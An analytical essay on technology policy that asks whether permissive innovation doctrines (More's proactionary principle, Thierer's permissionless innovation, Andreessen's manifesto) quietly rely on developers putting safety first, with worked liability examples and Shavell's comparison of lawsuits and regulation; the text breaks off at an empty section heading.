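# Do permissive innovation doctrines assume that AI developers put safety first?

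## What do the permissive innovation doctrines say?

Permissive innovation doctrines are views in technology policy that let people build and sell new technology by default and place the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict it. The two best-known examples are the proactionary principle, from philosopher Max More's *The Proactionary Principle* (2004), and permissionless innovation, from policy analyst Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). Both men wrote against the precautionary principle, the view that governments may restrict a technology that could plausibly cause serious harm before anyone has proved that it does. More's main examples were chemicals and genetically modified crops, while Thierer's were internet services, drones and home genetic tests. Thierer has since applied the same argument to artificial intelligence.

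A permissive doctrine lets a company release a product without asking anyone, so it has to rely on some mixture of the company, its customers, courts and agencies to keep people safe. The company might make the product safe because its staff care about the people who use it or because an accident would be expensive. Customers might see the danger and stay away. If neither happens, a court or an agency can step in once people have been harmed. The mixture has to work even when a safer product means a smaller profit.

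### The precautionary principle

Precaution is an older idea than permissive innovation. In the Breakthrough Institute's *The Proactionary Principle*, Steve Fuller traces precaution to the German *Vorsorgeprinzip* of the early nineteenth century, which called for forest conservation so that each generation would have a comparable stock of wood. No single wording of the principle became standard, and the versions differ in important ways.

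The weak form comes from the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Its Principle 15 applies only to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and it bars governments from using scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against them. It does not close the market to new products or require developers to prove anything.

The strong form of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, scholars, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The convenor published their statement in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm is serious, and contains no cost test. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity rather than on the public.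 The participants objected that existing policy gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left the injured to prove what had hurt them.

Critics of precaution usually have the strong form in mind, or something stronger. Thierer describes precaution as the belief that developers must first prove their inventions harmless to people, existing laws and "cultural norms", a demand that does not appear in the Wingspread statement. Although More separates the weak form from the strong one and quotes Rio, he calls every version inadequate and skewed against progress. Several of his later objections, such as the complaint about who must prove safety, do not apply to the Rio wording.

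### The proactionary principle and permissionless innovation

Max More based the first version of the proactionary principle on discussions at the Vital Progress Summit, which the Extropy Institute held in 2004. The institute belonged to the transhumanist movement, whose members want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. More argues that because people's freedom to innovate is highly valuable to humanity, those who propose restrictions must justify them.

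The revised *Proactionary Principle* (version 1.2, 2005) sets out how to judge a proposed restriction. The assessor must count the restriction's costs, including the benefits people would forgo, as fully as the technology's direct effects. The assessor should consider a restriction only if the harm is both significantly probable and severe. If the activity also has benefits, the assessor then discounts the harm according to how well people could adapt to it. Where a technology does both good and harm, More prefers compensation and repair to prohibition. His argument relies heavily on losses that go unseen. He contends that if earlier societies had applied the precautionary principle widely, they would have gone without chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

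"Permissionless innovation" originally had a narrower meaning. In 2006 Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet's basic protocols, told a US Senate committee about an environment of "innovation without permission", meaning permission from network owners. As Cerf explains in his *Prepared Statement of Vinton G. Cerf* (2006), Tim Berners-Lee did not have to ask them before releasing the software behind the World Wide Web. Cerf credited this freedom partly to the internet's design and partly to Federal Communications Commission rules that had long stopped carriers from discriminating between services. The commission had just dropped those rules for broadband, and Cerf asked Congress to restore them. (He was speaking for Google, which stood to pay if carriers began to charge for access.) Three years later Cerf, Crocker, Reed and colleagues called themselves advocates for "permissionless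 innovation" in their *FCC Net Neutrality Letter* (2009), which also supported regulation.

Thierer credits Cerf, but changes whose permission is at stake. Thierer's "permission question" is whether inventors must seek approval from public officials before they develop and deploy their inventions. Thierer answers that they need not, unless someone can make a compelling case that the invention will do serious harm, and that "problems, if they develop at all, can be addressed later". Geoffrey Manne, in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"* (2014), complained that people were misusing Thierer's phrase to attack private contracts. Manne then learned that Cerf's sense had come first, and accepted that the newer one was the "bastardized" version, but still preferred it. For Cerf, small firms could innovate freely because the law restrained the large firms that owned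 the wires, whereas Thierer's innovators mainly need freedom from the law.

Thierer's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) treats the proactionary principle and permissionless innovation as the same idea. That is close enough for most purposes, though More gives far more attention to how an assessor should weigh a restriction. The doctrine is still in use, and Thierer's most recent statements of it include *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026).

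### The default, the burden of proof and the timing of control

The doctrines differ on what happens if nobody intervenes, who has to prove what, and whether controls apply before a release or after an injury.

| Doctrine | Default | Burden of proof | Timing of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak precaution | Open, but the state may act early | Not assigned | Before the science is settled |
| Strong precaution | Closed once a threat of harm appears | The developer must show that the activity is harmless | Before release |
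| Proactionary principle | Open | Whoever wants a restriction must show probable and severe harm | Mostly after harm, by compensation and repair |
| Permissionless innovation | Open | Whoever wants a restriction must make a compelling case of serious harm | Mostly after harm, through courts, recalls and consumer law |

The burden of proof matters most when little is known, as is usual with a new technology, because if the evidence is thin on both sides, the side that has to prove its case loses. In Thierer's *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right* (2023), precaution treats an invention as guilty until proven innocent, and permissionless innovation does the reverse. The comparison to a court is limited because courts presume innocence to protect the accused from wrongful punishment. When a product is wrongly presumed safe, the harm falls on its users and bystanders, and the developer often holds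 most of the evidence that could have shown whether it was safe.

Lawyers distinguish an ex ante rule, which a product must satisfy before release (a licence or a test, for instance), from an ex post remedy, which follows harm (damages, a fine or a recall). Thierer thinks ex post remedies are generally better, because many faults appear only once a product is in use and a rule written in advance may guard against the wrong danger. However, Thierer accepts strict precaution for harms such as those that are highly probable, irreversible or catastrophic, and puts autonomous weapons in that group.

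In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), an engineer who writes as prof serious opposes rules for speculative harms but wants money spent on the technical capacity to spot real ones and intervene quickly. On this view, a state that waits for evidence of harm before regulating still needs to be well equipped.

A government can also choose the default and the timing separately. For example, it could let every company sell without a licence but require each one to publish its safety tests before selling.

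In AI, release is a doubtful place to draw the line. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they test and use these models internally before the public can reach them. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes badly designed experiments in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on the firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not yet released the models involved, so a test that applied only on the day of release would have come too late.

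### Medicines, digital services and an invented headband

Most countries already use two approaches side by side, which Larouche and Yu call protective and permissive in *Between Permission and Protection* (2025). Their main examples are medicines and digital services.

Under the protective approach, the law marks out a class of products that nobody may sell without prior authorisation. To get authorisation, a drug company, for example, must show by trials that its drug is safe, that it works and that the factory can make it to a constant quality. After the launch, the company must keep watching for side effects and report them. The permissive approach covers everything else, and Larouche and Yu date it to the Industrial Revolution at the latest. A company may sell what it likes, subject to the general law, and warnings, recalls and lawsuits deal with what goes wrong.

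Either approach can keep a good product from people who would have benefited (a Type I error, in Larouche and Yu's terms) or let a harmful one through (a Type II error). The protective approach accepts more Type I errors to reduce Type II errors, and the permissive approach does the opposite. Neither eliminates the error it tries to reduce. Larouche and Yu cite a 25-year-old estimate, which they say experts still consider accurate, that adverse drug reactions kill about 197,000 people a year in the European Union, despite all the testing.

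To see the difference, suppose a small firm makes a headband that passes a faint current through the scalp to help people sleep. It works, but it also causes a seizure within a year in one of every 2,000 users, and nobody knows this yet.

If the law treats the headband as it treats medicines, the firm must prove to a regulator that it is safe before selling any. Suppose the firm runs a year-long trial on 1,000 people. The chance that nobody has a seizure is (1 − 1/2,000)^1,000, or about 61 per cent, so the headband will probably pass. The firm would need about 6,000 volunteers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one seizure. If the trial misses the fault, it would have to show up in the injury reports that the firm must collect and submit after the launch.

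Under the permissive approach, the firm sells the headband at once, so its first customers in effect serve as the trial. If 200,000 people buy it and use it for a year, about 100 of them will have a seizure. Each sees a different doctor, and some never mention the headband. The first to sue must persuade a court that the device caused the injury, while the firm holds the sales and complaint records. A recall may follow.

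Suppose instead that the headband is harmless. The permissive approach gives 200,000 people better sleep straight away. Under the protective approach, they wait for years, or the firm gives up because it cannot afford 6,000 volunteers, and nobody counts the sleep lost. The economist Sam Peltzman argued similarly in 1973 that the costs and delays of American drug regulation could add to illness and death. Larouche and Yu answer that finding out whether a product is good places a burden on someone under any system, and the choice of system determines who bears it and when.

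According to the same paper, even a protective system can end up relying on the developer for safety, because a licensing authority learns most of what it knows from the applicant. A congressional report that Larouche and Yu cite found that the American aviation regulator had delegated too much of its authority to Boeing's engineers before two 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019. The paper also notes that a permissive system ordinarily relies heavily on lawsuits, but digital services largely escape the strict liability that applies to defective physical goods. Lawmakers around the turn of the century also gave online intermediaries broad immunity. If the firm had sold its sleep aid as an online service, an injured customer might have had a much weaker claim. The commercial internet, Thierer's model of success, therefore developed while one of the main ex post remedies was weak.

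### Motives and incentives

Developers' motives can differ from their financial incentives, even within a single company. Chinmayi Sharma argues in *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) that AI engineers often want to do good but work for profit-seeking companies, which may tell them not to build the better system. Sharma proposes licensing engineers as a profession, so that an individual's wish to do good has some institutional support.

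Two assumptions about developers follow from this distinction. The *benevolence assumption* is that developers put safety first because they care about it. The weaker *incentive assumption* is that developers act safely because liability, reputation or competition makes it in their interest, so someone who doubts that developers care about safety can still accept it.

A founder who cares about safety and one who doesn't are hard to tell apart from outside as long as safety is profitable. If the headband firm expects lawsuits to cost more than a redesign, both founders will order the redesign. Their choices will differ when the redesign costs more than the lawsuits would, or when no customer is ever likely to trace a seizure to the device. So a firm's conduct when safety loses money is much better evidence of its motives than a good record under strong liability.

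Incentives also depend on conditions that permissive writers do not always state. Larouche and Yu say one is competition, because customers cannot respond to a dangerous product by switching if there is no alternative. They conclude that neither existing approach suits AI, and suggest a third in which companies discuss a product's likely effects with regulators and others while still inventing it. But this approach also depends on companies being willing to talk frankly, and Larouche and Yu concede that companies may have little incentive to do so.

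Someone can defend a permissive doctrine without either assumption, by granting that some developers will be careless and will sometimes benefit from it, but holding that the gains from new technology exceed the damage. This is plausible for sleep aids and most consumer gadgets, because a bad product hurts a limited number of people before someone withdraws it. The argument weakens as the worst possible accident gets larger and harder to reverse, because a single such accident could cancel many gains.

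## Do their authors assume that developers put safety first?

None of the main permissive authors claims that developers put safety first. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen says outright that markets can work without good intentions. More and Thierer rely mainly on the incentive assumption. But they also recommend measures that work only if developers act in good faith, and for some dangers their proposals offer little other protection.

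### Andreessen and Adam Smith

Andreessen (2023) writes in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that markets "do not require people to be perfect, or even well intentioned". He supports this with Adam Smith's remark that we owe our dinner to the self-interest of the butcher, the brewer and the baker rather than to their kindness. He also cites the economist David Friedman's point that people do things for one another out of love, for money or because someone forces them. Andreessen thinks love cannot sustain a large economy and force has failed, which leaves money.

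Andreessen relies on what he calls market discipline rather than good intentions. When buyers stay away, the seller has to improve or close. Smith was explaining why the baker bakes at all, but his explanation also covers why the baker makes safe bread, as long as customers can tell whose loaf made them ill and can buy from someone else. It does not cover a neighbour whose house catches fire from the baker's oven. The neighbour may never have bought any bread, and so needs a lawsuit or a fire code. Andreessen does not discuss liability, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that he mentions regulation only when he lists regulatory capture (the bending of regulation to serve the industry it should restrain) among his enemies.

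Andreessen also lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the names for what he describes as a sixty-year campaign against technology. At many internet companies, trust and safety teams look for harmful uses of the product. Without such teams or the courts, customers are the main check left on developers, so Andreessen's assumption about incentives relies on considerably fewer checks than More's or Thierer's.

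Andreessen also argues in the manifesto that innovation is philanthropic whatever the innovator wants, citing the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 per cent of the economic value it produces. The figure is a good reason to worry about discouraging inventors, but it only covers benefits, and a company may bear just a small share of the harm it does too. In *Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimism*, the economist Joshua Gans objected to a related claim, that profits do not conflict with a welfare system that protects the vulnerable. Gans allowed that this might be true in principle but wrote that history shows otherwise.

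### More's duties and his disinterested experts

More revised his principle several times, changing whom it binds. The 2004 version of *The Proactionary Principle* sets out "several imperatives when restrictive measures are proposed", so a developer whom nobody is trying to restrict has no duties under it. By July 2005, More had rewritten the opening so that the responsibilities fall on anyone considering whether to "develop, deploy, or restrict" a technology. The firm with the sleep headband would now have to assess its own product as carefully as a regulator would have to assess a ban. But More attaches no penalty to neglecting this duty, so the firm will perform it only if it wants to or if something else makes it prudent.

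In the same revision, More asks assessors to reduce bias by choosing "disinterested experts", having someone play devil's advocate and using review panels as a form of audit. This counts against the idea that he trusts developers, because someone who believed they put safety first would have less need of experts with no stake in the result.

But More does not say who would appoint or pay these experts. If the headband firm picks its own panel, the members know that it can pick different people next time. A panel paid by the state is independent of the firm, but it needs a legal right to see the firm's test results, and a state that can demand test results before a sale already has part of an ex ante regime. A university or an insurer could pay instead, but without some bargaining power it would see only what the firm chose to show.

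In November 2005, More circulated a new draft of *The Proactionary Principle* that kept the experts but still gave them no sponsor. In his 2013 chapter for *The Transhumanist Reader*, he dropped the phrase but kept the review panels, and warned that lobbyists and "interest-based biases" can distort an assessment. He also described regulatory capture as a danger of the precautionary principle, because vague rules give officials discretion that others can exploit. A company could exploit a review panel in much the same way, and More does not consider how to prevent it.

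For harm that has already happened, More turns to the common law, which judges build up case by case. He writes that it holds people liable for the injuries they cause, in proportion to how foreseeable the risk was. He is firmer in his 2013 chapter, where he argues that the producer should bear the cost of the harm (or the user, if the user was at fault), and that whoever is responsible should make restitution "swiftly". This comes close to the incentive assumption, although he writes more about who should pay than about whether the prospect of paying will make a developer careful.

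He also contends that the precautionary principle "dismisses liability". European environmental policy is a counterexample, since it combines precaution with a rule that the polluter should pay, as the environmental news site edie reported. The theory behind that rule relies entirely on the incentive assumption. A polluter who must compensate the victims will keep cutting pollution until the next cut costs more than the compensation it would avoid, even if the polluter doesn't care about the harm.

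When liability depends on foreseeable risk, a firm that never tests its new headband for seizures can later say that nobody foresaw them. Courts try to prevent this by asking what a reasonable firm would have known, but the injured person then has to prove it, perhaps years later. Restitution can also be slow. In what the European Environment Agency calls an extreme example, victims of the methylmercury poisoning at Minamata Bay waited almost fifty years, from 1956 to 2004, for fair compensation and legal recognition of who was responsible.

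One passage in More reads like a defence of developers' character. He complains that precaution makes innovators prove their products safe after others have portrayed them as "indifferent to the common good and interested only in profiting". But he could object to judging developers without evidence and still think the portrayal might be true. He criticises the motives of the other side much more readily. He describes activists who impose their values without troubling about evidence, and in 2013 he adds regulators who enjoy expanding their powers and established businesses that use precaution to keep rivals out. He does not similarly describe a company that launches a product too early because it needs the revenue.

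More's preferred alternatives to restriction are mostly voluntary. In an article based on a lecture about nanotechnology, More (2006) suggests industry standards, self-regulation, published report cards and pressure from socially responsible investment funds. He argues that regulation would do little against terrorists, since nobody would submit a weapon to an agency for approval. That is true, but terrorists would ignore industry standards too. Regulation can still affect ordinary companies, which will usually file the paperwork the law demands and may not run a test unless the law requires it.

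### Fuller and Lipinska's case for risk

Steve Fuller and Veronika Lipinska developed More's idea in their book *The Proactionary Imperative*. Fuller summarizes the outlook in his article *The Proactionary Principle*. He writes that welfare states put protecting people first, while a proactionary would put promoting them first. He argues that human progress depends on calculated risks, and that people who avoid such risks may leave everyone in greater danger. As evidence, he suggests that today's ethics boards would object to much of the pathbreaking laboratory research done on humans and other mammals before about 1980. Fuller acknowledges that proactionaries may overstate their case.

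Fuller's argument is of a different kind from Andreessen's or Thierer's. He accepts some harm as necessary for learning, so his argument does not depend on developers preventing it, whether out of kindness or self-interest. It does depend on everyone learning from the harm, which becomes a problem in his one practical example. Entrepreneurs have proposed laboratory ships stationed just outside territorial waters, where vetted volunteers could sign private contracts to join experiments too risky for ordinary approval. Fuller says the project will meet its scientific aims only if all the results, good or bad, become public.

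He also notes that venture capitalists were starting to invest. An investor in a drug that injures volunteers has a reason to keep quiet about the injuries, and the ship is where it is to escape the authority that could compel publication. Unless the contracts require publication and somebody enforces them, Fuller's condition depends on people honestly reporting results that would lose them money.

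### Thierer's remedies

In the 2016 edition of his book, Thierer denies that permissionless innovation is an "absolutist position" or a way of "protecting corporate profits". He says its purpose is to benefit people as citizens and consumers. He places responses to a risky technology on a scale from prohibition and anticipatory regulation to resilience (education, labels, self-regulation) and adaptation (learning by experience). He generally prefers the last two, backed by existing law.

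His remedies do not all ask the same thing of a developer.

| Remedy | Why a developer would act | Good faith or incentive? |
|---|---|---|
| Tort law and class actions | Fear of damages | Incentive |
| Contract law | Damages for a broken promise | Incentive, once the firm has made a promise |
| Consumer protection | Orders and settlements | Incentive |
| Social norms and press attention | Fear of losing customers | Incentive, if outsiders can see the harm |
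| Safety, privacy and security by design | Reputation or professional conscience | Some of each |
| Self-regulation and codes of conduct | Reputation or a wish to do right | Good faith, unless outsiders can punish a breach |
| Voluntary labels and disclosure | Customers want information | Good faith where the news is bad |
| Educating users | None needed | Neither, since users protect themselves |

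Even the remedies that rely on incentives have gaps. A company that promises nothing about safety can't be penalized for breaking a promise. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair practices only if the injury is substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and the benefits do not outweigh it. The commission does not pursue speculative harms. Thierer considers this restraint a strength, and it probably is one for minor annoyances.

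Safety by design is the hardest to classify. Thierer points out that companies have an incentive to keep their own systems free of viruses and data breaches. He also relies heavily on privacy and safety professionals inside firms, whose association grew from a few hundred members in 2000 to almost 14,000 by 2013. These professionals, he writes, must respond to users' concerns and weigh the service the public wants against its possible ill effects. That growth shows that companies were hiring such people, but it is little evidence of what happens when one of them advises against a profitable launch, since the company can overrule its own employee.

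Thierer wants companies to be careful. He thinks precaution is often wiser when families, businesses and other groups choose it for themselves than when the state imposes it on everyone, and he warns against turning every sensible ethical principle into a law. Someone who holds this view expects developers to follow some good principles that no law enforces. Concern for their reputation may make them do so, but where it doesn't, Thierer is relying on the benevolence assumption.

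Thierer states the incentive assumption most clearly at the end of his discussion of tort law, where he writes that firms have "powerful incentives" to improve the security of their systems and so avoid liability, bad press and lost customers. He makes a similar point about carmakers, whose reputations suffer if hackers can take control of their cars. As evidence that courts can keep up, he quotes John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who judged that they have generally handled new products well. Villasenor's judgment is about legal doctrine, and Thierer gives no figures in this passage on how much extra care the threat of a lawsuit produces.

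One of Thierer's own stories suggests that competition can discourage caution. Free World Dialup, an early internet telephone company, asked the Federal Communications Commission to confirm that telephone regulations did not apply to it. The commission agreed, but took 18 months. Skype's founders, who were based abroad, did not wait for American approval and gained a head start of about two years. Free World Dialup eventually closed. The story does show, as Thierer intends, that asking permission can put a firm at a disadvantage. But a firm that spent the same 18 months on safety tests would have fallen just as far behind a rival that skipped them, however much its founders cared about their customers.

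### Immunity for online intermediaries

Three pages after the passage on powerful incentives, Thierer asks lawmakers to protect online intermediaries from "punishing liability", the same phrase he has just used for what keeps firms careful. Intermediaries, such as eBay, YouTube and Wikipedia's host, carry material that other people post. American law already gave them broad protection under Section 230, and Thierer thinks many would not have survived without it. He would rather the law pursue the user who did wrong.

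This apparent contradiction has a reasonable defence. Liability encourages care when the party who pays could have prevented the harm at a sensible cost. A website with millions of users cannot check everything they write. If it were liable for all of it, its safest course would be to delete anything doubtful, including much that was true and useful, or to stop accepting posts.

The 2 per cent figure that Andreessen borrows from Nordhaus strengthens the defence. Suppose a service creates $100 million in value, its owner keeps $2 million of that, and its users do $5 million of harm to others. Society is $95 million better off with the service, but an owner who had to pay for all the harm would lose $3 million and shut it down.

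But this defence applies more widely than Thierer needs, because makers of physical products also keep only part of the value they create, and full liability could drive some of their worthwhile products off the market too. If liability can deter too much, a permissive author has to explain when it deters the right amount, and saying that firms have powerful incentives does not explain that. Pursuing the user directly also works only if the victim can identify the user and the user has money. When a scammer is anonymous or abroad, the victim may recover nothing. Of the three incentives Thierer lists, the platform has then lost liability and faces only bad press and lost customers, which do little if the victims are not customers or the harm never becomes public.

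So the immunity is a defensible exception rather than a contradiction, as long as it applies only where Thierer's reasoning does. That reasoning covers harm that one person does using another's service, but not injuries caused by a company's own product. An AI developer whose own model wrote the dangerous instructions would need a further argument for immunity.

### The exception for catastrophic harm

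Thierer says that readers of the first edition mostly wanted to know when precaution does make sense, so he added a section to answer them. He writes that precaution may be justified when a harm is highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. He suggests calling this narrower rule an "anti-catastrophe principle", and gives uranium and bazookas as examples of things that governments rightly restrict. He repeats the five features in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, where he also disputes that more powerful AI systems are necessarily more dangerous.

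Thierer never quite settles whether a harm needs all five features or only some of them, though he joins them with "and". Suppose a new technology has a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people. If all five features are required, the exception would not apply, because the harm is improbable. But the expected loss is 10,000 lives, and the cost-benefit analysis that Thierer demands for every proposed rule would count it in full, so his list and his method can give different answers.

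More's position is similar, since he too requires a harm to be probable as well as severe. In 2013 he discussed the possibility that a superintelligent AI or an engineered virus could wipe out humanity. He wrote that people should talk about such risks without becoming obsessive, and that stopping progress is itself risky. If someone is going to build a dangerous virus, he argued, everyone else had better develop faster ways to detect and defeat it. That is sensible advice for dealing with an attacker who will ignore the law anyway, but it is less helpful for dealing with a legitimate company that could build something dangerous by accident.

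It makes sense for a permissive author to make an exception for catastrophes, because remedies after the fact fail there. No court can repair an irreversible disaster, and a company cannot pay out more than it has. Its owners therefore lose no more in a catastrophe that costs ten times the company's assets than in one that just bankrupts it. But this is equally true when the catastrophe is unlikely. If the law may not intervene beforehand because a disaster is improbable, and cannot compensate anyone afterwards because it is too big, then much depends on whether the developer cares about people beyond what the company stands to lose. In these cases the permissive argument depends on the benevolence assumption, and neither Thierer nor More says so.

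### The argument, premise by premise

More and Thierer share the argument set out below. Andreessen and Fuller would accept parts of it, but neither makes it in full.

1. New technologies bring large benefits, many of which nobody can foresee.
2. Rules that apply before release delay or prevent some of those benefits.
3. People can notice, stop and repair most harms after release.
4. Courts, agencies, customers and the press make developers pay for those harms.
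5. Developers who expect to pay take care in advance.
6. Norms, self-regulation and good design deal with much of what the law misses.
7. People can recognise the few harms that would be beyond repair, and make an exception for them.
8. Therefore the law should allow new technology by default, and whoever wants a restriction must make the case for it.

The premises about benefits and delay don't depend on developers' motives. In discussing self-driving cars, Thierer notes that more than 30,000 people die on American roads each year, mostly because of drivers' errors. Suppose a careless company's cars would cut the toll to 20,000, and that with more care it could have reached 15,000. Allowing the cars would still save more than 10,000 lives a year, so these premises can by themselves support allowing a careless company's cars.

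However, these numbers do not show that the cars should go on sale without rules. If a safety standard delayed them by a year and then forced companies to take the extra care, 10,000 more people would die during the delay, but 5,000 fewer would die every year afterwards, making up the loss in two years. If the delay were ten years, that would take twenty. The first two premises support letting people have the technology. To rule out the standard, a permissive author also has to show that the delay would be long, that the standard would not work or that companies would take the extra care without it.

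The claim that people can notice harms and stop them in time doesn't explicitly mention developers, but it depends on them to share what they know, because they see the test results and complaints first. If the headband firm keeps quiet about the first ten seizures, the public learns of them later and more people get hurt. Either good faith or a law requiring firms to report injuries would solve this problem. If regulation proves necessary, Thierer prefers disclosure rules to tighter restrictions, while More asks assessors to keep the process open to everyone it affects but doesn't oblige companies to hand over their data.

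The incentive assumption is enough for the next two premises, about paying and taking care. Thierer states it openly. Whether it is true depends on facts about courts and markets that could differ between industries.

The premise about norms and self-regulation depends partly on firms meaning well. Some codes of conduct have force because a firm that breaks them loses business or invites a stricter law. Carmakers may agree on security practices for these reasons. But if nobody outside a firm can tell whether it follows the code, only its own scruples would make it comply.

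The last premise before the conclusion is that people can recognise catastrophic harms in advance. This too depends on developers' candour, because whoever wants a restriction has to make the case for it, often with evidence that only the developer has. A developer that put safety first would hand over that evidence even if a ban followed, but one that responded only to incentives would hesitate because it might lose the product.

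### Is the assumption hidden?

Defenders of the doctrines have a good answer to the charge that they secretly trust developers. Andreessen explicitly rejects the idea, Thierer explains what makes firms careful, and More wants producers to be liable. Thierer is not naive about companies either. He accuses them of exaggerating online dangers to sell protective software, and in the R Street interview he mentions the complaint that AI companies want regulation as a "moat" against competitors.

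The defenders can also argue that people should be free to innovate whether or not they are virtuous. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool wrote in 1983 that communications law should punish wrongs after the fact rather than restrain people beforehand, and Thierer would extend this rule to all technology. On this view, we can let people invent without assuming they are careful, just as we let people speak freely without assuming they are honest. If that is the real foundation of the doctrine, the doctrine needs neither the benevolence assumption nor the incentive assumption.

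I think this reply works only up to a point, because Thierer does not rest his case on freedom alone.

He also promises that the benefits of innovation almost always outweigh the harms and that society will cope with the problems that arise. Whether these predictions come true depends partly on how developers behave.

The argument that the assumption is hidden starts with what Thierer leaves out. He explains at length why people exaggerate the dangers of technology, and his reasons are plausible: journalists want attention, researchers want funding, and established firms want protection from newcomers. But his chapter on policy doesn't list reasons why a company might play down the dangers of its own product, such as profit. His remedies include voluntary codes and in-house professionals, but he doesn't say what happens when these conflict with a launch date. Some of the protection he offers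 therefore depends on companies restraining themselves, and a reader could finish the book without noticing this.

For ordinary products, it is mostly unfair to say that permissive authors assume developers put safety first. Thierer and More name the incentives they rely on, so a critic who doubts those incentives is disagreeing with a stated premise. The charge is much fairer where only the developer knows about a danger, or where a disaster is too unlikely to justify a rule beforehand and too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. A permissive author could remove much of the first problem by accepting that developers should have a legal duty to report dangerous test results, which would keep the product on sale and leave the burden of proof unchanged. The second problem is harder to solve, because any rule strong enough to replace the developer's conscience would have to apply before the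 harm, on evidence that Thierer's exception treats as too weak.

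## When does the pursuit of profit make a product safe?

A company that wants only profit will still pay for a precaution that saves the company more than it costs. For society, a precaution is worth having if it costs less than the harm it prevents, whoever would have suffered it. When Thierer writes that firms have powerful incentives to be careful, he assumes that these two tests usually give the same answer. They often do for cheap precautions, but ordinary facts about courts and company finances can make the answers differ for expensive ones.

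### What a precaution is worth to the company

Suppose a company stores toxic gas on the edge of a city. A serious leak would do $10 billion of harm, nearly all of it to people who live nearby. The chance of a leak over the life of the storage site is 2.4 per cent. A second containment wall would cost $40 million and reduce that chance to 1.6 per cent. The wall would prevent an expected $80 million of harm (0.8 per cent of $10 billion), twice its cost.

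A company that cares only about profit builds the wall only if

q × k × min(H, A) × d > c

Here c is the cost of the precaution, and d is the amount by which it lowers the chance of harm. H is the size of the harm, and A is everything the company owns. The company counts only the smaller of H and A, because a court can't collect more than the company owns. If the harm happens, q is the chance that the company has to pay. The discount factor k is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces a payment more the later it comes.

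| Situation | Expected saving from the wall | Does the company spend $40 million on it? |
|---|---|---|
| The company is certain to pay, in full and at once | $80 million | Yes |
| It has a 40 per cent chance of having to pay | $32 million | No |
| It owns only $2 billion | $16 million | No |
| It pays ten years later and discounts at 10 per cent a year | About $31 million | No |
| All three problems at once | About $2.5 million | No |

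When liability is certain, prompt and full, the company builds the wall even if its owners do not care about the neighbours. In all the other rows, it does not build the wall, even though the benefit to society would be twice the cost. Delay has a large effect because, at a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, a payment due in ten years counts for only 39 per cent of the same payment today. A court can make up for this by adding interest to the award, but the interest does not affect a manager who decided against the wall and retired before the trial.

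The wall is worth twice its cost, so it stops being profitable for the company if its expected saving falls by more than half. This would happen if the company had a less than 50 per cent chance of having to pay, assets below $5 billion, or a wait of more than about seven years before paying. Smaller reductions can also combine to have this effect. Even for a company with $8 billion in assets, an 80 per cent chance of having to pay and a three-year wait, the wall would save only about $38 million, which is less than it costs.

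If the wall cost $2 million, however, the company would build it even with all three problems at once. Profit is a fairly reliable reason to take cheap precautions against large harms, even when liability is weak. It is a less reliable reason to take expensive ones, including long launch delays.

### Lawsuits and safety rules

The economist Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four things that determine whether a society should control a risk through lawsuits or through safety rules:

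1. Whether the authority or the company knows more about the risk.
2. Whether the company could pay for all the harm.
3. Whether it might escape a lawsuit.
4. How much each system costs to run.

Lawsuits have an advantage over rules when a company knows more than its regulator, because they let the company choose its precautions. A regulator might order a wall when the engineers on site know that a $4 million valve would work just as well. Lawsuits also usually cost less to run, since courts spend money mainly after accidents, whereas inspectors have to visit every site, including those that would never have had an accident. Rules have the advantage when a company might be unable to pay for the harm it causes (a low A in the formula) or might escape a lawsuit (a low q).

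Shavell judged existing practice broadly sensible. Societies mostly leave ordinary accidents, such as a slip on a shop floor, to the courts, and they directly regulate activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, such as a cloud of gas over a city. On this view, the choice between a permissive default and a stricter one has to be made for each technology, according to which kind of accident it is more likely to cause.

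The point about knowledge is a good argument for permissive innovation, because regulators tend to know least about the newest products. But a company's better knowledge protects people only if the company acts on it. The gas company with $2 billion, for example, knows what the wall would do and still doesn't build it.

Choosing between lawsuits and regulation is harder for rare disasters. According to *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, lawsuits work better for very unlikely events, because writing and enforcing a rule for each one is expensive, but regulation works better when companies are too poor to pay for the harm they cause. Both conditions apply to a very unlikely accident that would bankrupt the company. The size of the stakes can help decide between them. In the gas example, the wall is worth $40 million more than it costs, so inspections that got it built would be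 worthwhile even at $10 million a site.

A society can also use both liability and regulation. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that neither alone produces the right amount of care. The regulator knows too little, and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak if the company might escape it or be unable to pay. Using both was generally better, because regulation sets a minimum and liability gives a company that knows its site is unusually dangerous a reason to go further.

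Safety rules might even encourage innovation. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) argue in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* that because courts make mistakes, the risk of losing a lawsuit may keep even a careful company from launching a useful product. If an authority sets a safety standard in advance, and meeting it protects companies from some or all liability, more of them may enter the market. This result comes from a theoretical model and depends on an authority that can write a reasonable standard. Still, it counts against the permissive premise that rules before release mainly delay or prevent benefits, because uncertainty about lawsuits can also prevent benefits.

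### Companies that cannot pay

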